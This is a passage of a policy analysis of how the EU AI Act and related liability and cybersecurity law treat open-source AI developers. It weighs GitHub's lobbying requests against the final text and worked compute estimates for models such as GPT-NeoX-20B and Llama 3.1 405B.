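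But discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss are not by themselves grounds for a claim under this directive. An applicant rejected by a biased recruitment tool has to rely on other law, without the help in proving causation that the withdrawn proposal would have given. The AI Act treats hiring as a high-risk use, so the gap is in an area where lawmakers particularly expected harm. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) concludes that the withdrawal affects victims more than businesses.

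But the lost directive might not have helped this applicant much. As Verfassungsblog explains, it would have left the definition of fault to national law, and one of its recitals suggested that it did not cover harm from a human decision that the AI had only informed. An employer could have argued that a recruiter read the ranking and then decided for themselves.

GitHub had also expected the directive to push companies towards well-documented components. Product liability still gives them some reason to choose these, because a company without documentation will find it hard to rebut a presumption of defect. The incentive is weaker for harms such as discrimination, where that presumption is not available. Cihon's statement that the integrating company takes on the liability does not hold generally in EU law. The Product Liability Directive does not affect national claims based on fault, so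 a victim could in principle still sue a volunteer for negligence.

GitHub could hardly have foreseen the withdrawal in 2022, but its claim that liability law was enough for general-purpose models no longer holds. A replacement is uncertain. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist groups supporting Commission president Ursula von der Leyen were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring AI liability rules back. That month, Brando Benifei, a recipient of GitHub's April 2023 letter, discussed the case for a renewed European approach with Jahangir.

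### GitHub's and Microsoft's interests

GitHub hosts the code that an open-source exemption protects, and the clarification it requested about distributors would have protected the platform directly. GitHub asked for the same clarification in the Cyber Resilience Act and largely got it. Under that law's recitals, hosting software on an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it, and a platform is a distributor only if it supplies software commercially.

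GitHub also ships products. In the speech in which he asked for the exemption, Dohmke promoted Copilot, GitHub's AI programming assistant, which he said let developers write code in half the time. Under his principle, GitHub bears the compliance burden for Copilot, and Cihon said the company was committed to complying with the law. Their positions are consistent, but they placed little burden on GitHub, since writing code is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

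The Cyber Resilience Act was a harder test because it could have placed heavier duties on GitHub's own products. GitHub accepted that Enterprise Server, which it sells to businesses, would be regulated, but it asked lawmakers to delete the requirement to ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. It also asked them to remove or qualify the words "without delay" in the duty to fix vulnerabilities. GitHub had sensible reasons, including that some flaws cannot be exploited in practice. Still, it wanted a lighter burden for companies that ship products as well as for volunteers.

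Microsoft, which owns GitHub, proposed in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023) that governments license highly capable foundation models and the data centres that run them. A licence puts duties on the model's developer before anyone builds a product, so the proposal conflicts with Dohmke's principle. It also conflicts with GitHub's 2022 view that liability law was enough for general-purpose models.

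The proposal is easier to reconcile with the July 2023 coalition paper, in which GitHub accepted extra duties for models above a threshold. If the threshold were high enough, few volunteers would reach it. But a regulator can refuse a licence, and GitHub never accepted in its papers on the AI Act that a regulator might forbid a release. Licensed data centres are a particular problem for open models, because anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloaded copy. They would be much less of a problem for Microsoft, which rents out data centres and had invested heavily in OpenAI, whose leading models were closed.

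## What the final Act gave open-source developers

The AI Act as adopted in 2024 has three separate open-source rules, each with its own test, instead of a general exemption for open-source developers. One covers complete systems, another covers the parts that companies build into high-risk systems, and the third covers general-purpose models. Open source stayed controversial into the final negotiations, according to Orrick's *The EU AI Act Open Source Exceptions* (2024). Supporters of an exemption warned of harm to innovation and knowledge-sharing, while others worried about the security risks of models that anyone can download.

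### Systems and models

Article 2(12), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, exempts open-source AI systems from the Act, with three exceptions. The Act still applies to systems placed on the market or put into service as high-risk systems, systems banned under Article 5, and systems covered by the transparency rules in Article 50.

Those exceptions leave the exemption with little effect, because nearly all of the Act's duties for systems apply to one of the three groups. Other developers are exempt from a duty to support AI literacy among their staff. They may also be exempt from the duty to document and register a system that is used in a high-risk field but that its provider believes poses no significant risk.

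Article 2(12) does not exempt a volunteer who gives away a program for ranking job applicants, because hiring is a high-risk use whether or not the program is free. The Act's definitions may help the volunteer, since placing a system on the market requires a commercial activity, which a hobby project may not be. But putting a system into service does not require commercial activity, and it includes supplying the system directly to a deployer for first use. A court would have to decide whether a volunteer directly supplies a supermarket that downloads the program.

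More developers will have to deal with Article 50, which covers chatbots and synthetic media, as the legal scholar Smuha explains in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. Anyone who releases an open-source chatbot must design it so that users know they are dealing with AI. The developer of an open-source image generator must make the program mark its pictures in a machine-readable way, even though users can delete the code that adds the mark.

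All of this concerns systems, and Recital 97 confirms that a model on its own is not a system. That is close to what GitHub requested in 2022. In practice, someone who publishes a small model with one narrow purpose has no duties until somebody builds it into a system. But lawmakers drew the distinction so they could impose separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, which GitHub had hoped to avoid.

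### Research and public demos

Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Neither exclusion covers a typical open release, which is not limited to research. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act often fails to account for how AI researchers work.

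GitHub's coalition had worried about how the Act would affect researchers who put a new model online for outsiders to try. Lawmakers kept the clause on real-world testing, but it probably places little burden on most researchers. A demo outside the research exclusion is subject only to the duties that apply to its use, so developers must disclose that a public chatbot is AI but have no duties for a tool that sorts bird photographs. Real-world tests of high-risk systems are more difficult because the Act requires a formal testing plan for them.

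### Helping companies downstream

Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system must agree in writing with its suppliers on the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. This requirement does not apply to suppliers who offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under an open-source licence. Recital 89 only encourages these developers to publish model cards and data sheets, short standard descriptions of a model or dataset.

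This relief does not extend to general-purpose models. If a firm builds a recruitment tool on an openly licensed language model, the model's developers may need a written agreement with a firm they have never heard of. This seems unworkable when thousands of strangers download the same files. A court might find that someone who merely posts a model does not "supply" it, but the text does not settle the point.

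The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds "AI model" to the list of things a supplier might provide and makes breaches of the paragraph punishable by fines. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* keeps the open-source exemption and its exclusion of general-purpose models.

### Duties for general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models have four main duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*:

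- to keep technical documentation for the authorities
- to give documentation to companies that build on the model
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- to publish a summary of the content used for training

Article 53(2) lifts the first two if the licence allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if the provider publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Under Article 54(6), non-EU providers of such models also do not have to appoint a representative in the EU.

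The copyright and training-data duties remain because, as the European Commission's *Recital 104* explains, an open release does not necessarily reveal what data the developers used. That reason is sensible, and the duties partly address the problem of the company that cannot trace a fault in a model. But a summary of the training data contains much less than the dataset itself, so a firm that wants to know why its recruitment tool marks down women will rarely find the cause there.

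Articles 25 and 53 are also somewhat inconsistent. Article 53 exempts developers of open general-purpose models from writing documentation for the companies that use them, but under Article 25 they may have to agree in writing to give some of those companies the same information.

Models with systemic risk get none of the open-source exemptions in Articles 53 and 54. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* explains that the Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training uses more than 10^25 operations, though the Commission can change this threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

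### Two models against the thresholds

The Act does not say how much compute makes a model general-purpose, so the European Commission proposed a rule of thumb in 2025. According to its *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The rule is only indicative, so a narrow model above the threshold may fall outside the definition, and a versatile one below it may still qualify.

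A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022 under a permissive open-source licence. It has about 20.6 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 472 billion tokens, counting repeats:

6 × (20.6 × 10^9) × (472 × 10^9) ≈ 5.8 × 10^22

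This is a little over half the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. The same design would have crossed that threshold if trained on about 810 billion tokens, which is not many by 2026 standards.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the systemic-risk threshold and about 650 times the figure for GPT-NeoX-20B. The models would carry these duties:

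| Duty | GPT-NeoX-20B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes |
| Documentation for downstream companies | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Only if it counts as general-purpose | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Only if it counts as general-purpose | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission | No | Yes |
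| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | No | Yes |

Meta could argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk, and would be exempt from the last four duties if the Commission agreed. Otherwise, some of those duties would be awkward for any open release, because a company cannot protect weights from theft after it has published them, though it can evaluate the model beforehand.

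Neither developer is late. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

People who adapt somebody else's model rarely become providers of a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidance, this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, far beyond any volunteer's budget. The new provider's documentation would only have to cover the changes. Because a modified Llama 3.1 405B would still be above the systemic-risk threshold, its new provider would also have to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

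### What counts as open, and as free

Recital 102, which the German consultancy DATUREX reproduces, allows an open licence to require credit for the original provider and the same or comparable terms for copies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are strict about most other conditions. A licence does not qualify if it permits only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires companies with very many users to get separate permission. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires such permission above 700 million monthly users. This does not affect the 405B model, which gets no exemption anyway because it is above the systemic-risk threshold, but it matters for Meta's smaller models.

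The guidelines leave some room for narrow restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights. This could determine how the Act treats Bloom, the multilingual model whose licence forbids a list of uses. Bloom has 176 billion parameters and was trained on about 366 billion tokens, so the same formula gives 3.9 × 10^23, enough to count as general-purpose. Bloom's developers would have two of the four main duties if the Commission accepted the licence, and all four if it did not.

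Under the European Commission's *Recital 103*, a component also does not qualify for the relief if its developer charges for it or otherwise monetises it. Paid technical support counts as monetisation, as it did in Parliament's draft. Read literally, this would penalise a small project that earns a little from optional support, but the guidelines let a developer sell support as long as nobody has to buy it to use the model. Offering the model free to researchers while charging businesses for a commercial licence still counts as monetisation.

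Recital 103 also states that making a component available on an open repository, on a platform such as GitHub, is not "in itself" monetisation. Parliament's draft had gone further, stating that such an upload did not place the component on the market. In its guidelines, the Commission now takes nearly the opposite view of general-purpose models and lists downloads among the ways to place one on the market. EleutherAI could still argue that a non-profit's upload is not a commercial activity. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

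### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, did not change the open-source wording of Articles 2, 53 and 54. Its main effect on open-source developers so far has been to delay the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring until 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028. Until these rules start, the volunteer with the applicant-ranking program has no high-risk duties, and the written agreements under Article 25(4) are not compulsory.

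The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The transparency rules for systems took effect the same day, but generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output.

One amendment adds a burden for open-source developers. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose, and general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. It also applies to open-source releases, because Article 2(12) does not exempt systems that fall under Article 5.

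The only point about open-source releases in the amending law's recitals is that regulators should consider the method of release when judging how a provider responds to reported misuse. This gives some help to developers who cannot recall old copies, but they must still take precautions before release, such as cleaning the training data. The ban also covers systems whose safeguards users can get around without significant technical changes. A bare model is probably outside the ban because it is not a system. An open-source program that bundles the model with an interface is covered, even if its developer has never sold anything. Here the EU has moved away from Dohmke's principle that duties belong with companies that ship products.

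### The requests and the results

The table compares the final Act with the changes GitHub and its coalition asked lawmakers to make, so a protection already in an earlier draft does not count as a success.

| Request | Result | What the Act provides |
|---|---|---|
| Keep models apart from systems | Granted | A model alone is not an AI system, but general-purpose models have their own duties |
| Protect hosting platforms | Refused | No specific exemption from distributors' duties; the EU's general liability rules for online hosts still apply |
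| Widen the exclusion for research and testing | Refused | No exclusion for sharing models as such, or for real-world testing |
| Exempt open general-purpose models | Partly granted | No documentation or EU representative below the systemic-risk level; copyright and training-data duties remain |
| No duty to help downstream companies | Partly granted | Open-source components are exempt, general-purpose models are not |
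| Tiered duties | Granted | Lighter duties for most models, heavier ones for those with systemic risk |

The final Act's tiered rules require less of small open projects than the coalition's own July 2023 proposal would have. The coalition had accepted technical documentation and risk reduction requirements for all foundation models on the market, but the Act imposes neither on open models below the systemic-risk threshold.

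GitHub has been cautious in its public assessments of the Act. McKinley's reluctance to judge it in September 2024 was reasonable, because the Commission had not yet published its guidelines. In 2026 GitHub cited the EU's transparency code, a voluntary guide to compliance, as a model for California. This suggests that the company had come to see at least part of the EU's approach as workable, but it doesn't show what GitHub thinks of the exemptions.

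Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, has rightly criticised the result as complex. A developer who posts a language model, a demo of it and a few supporting tools has to check the compute, the licence, the source of any income and the purpose of the demo, and may get a different answer for each item. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* similarly warns developers that the exemptions "are not blank cheques". But some of the complexity comes from the kind of tailoring GitHub requested. The blanket exemption in Dohmke's speech would have been far simpler, but it would have exempted the largest open models along with the volunteers.

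### How much GitHub influenced the outcome

Under the final text of Article 2(12), as in GitHub's 2022 proposal, a high-risk use ends the exemption whether or not anybody pays. This is weak evidence that GitHub influenced the text, because GitHub had taken the idea from Axel Voss and most of the surrounding wording from the Legal Affairs Committee. Recital 103's list of what counts as payment closely follows a draft that GitHub and its allies commented on in April 2023 without asking for changes to it.

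The tiers are a better candidate for the campaign's influence, because the coalition proposed them in July 2023 and negotiators adopted something similar that December. But Spain, which then chaired the Council, was also promoting a tiered approach by October, and GitHub's co-signatories had campaigned for the July proposal as much as GitHub had. The coalition did not say what the threshold should measure, so the use of training compute was not its idea.

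National governments had more power over the last trilogue, since no deal was possible without the Council. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models and called for codes of conduct instead. Mistral, a French start-up that had published an open model two months earlier, and the German company Aleph Alpha had lobbied against strict rules. The three governments did not get what they wanted either, but they made it harder for Parliament to insist on its full list of duties.

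The relief from documentation requirements probably owes more to this pressure than to GitHub, whose coalition had already conceded the point. GitHub also had the least success with the request that mattered most to it, protection for hosting platforms. Its papers may well have helped officials understand how developers share models. If so, their influence is most likely to appear in the distinction between models and systems. No public record shows that any provision would have been different without GitHub.
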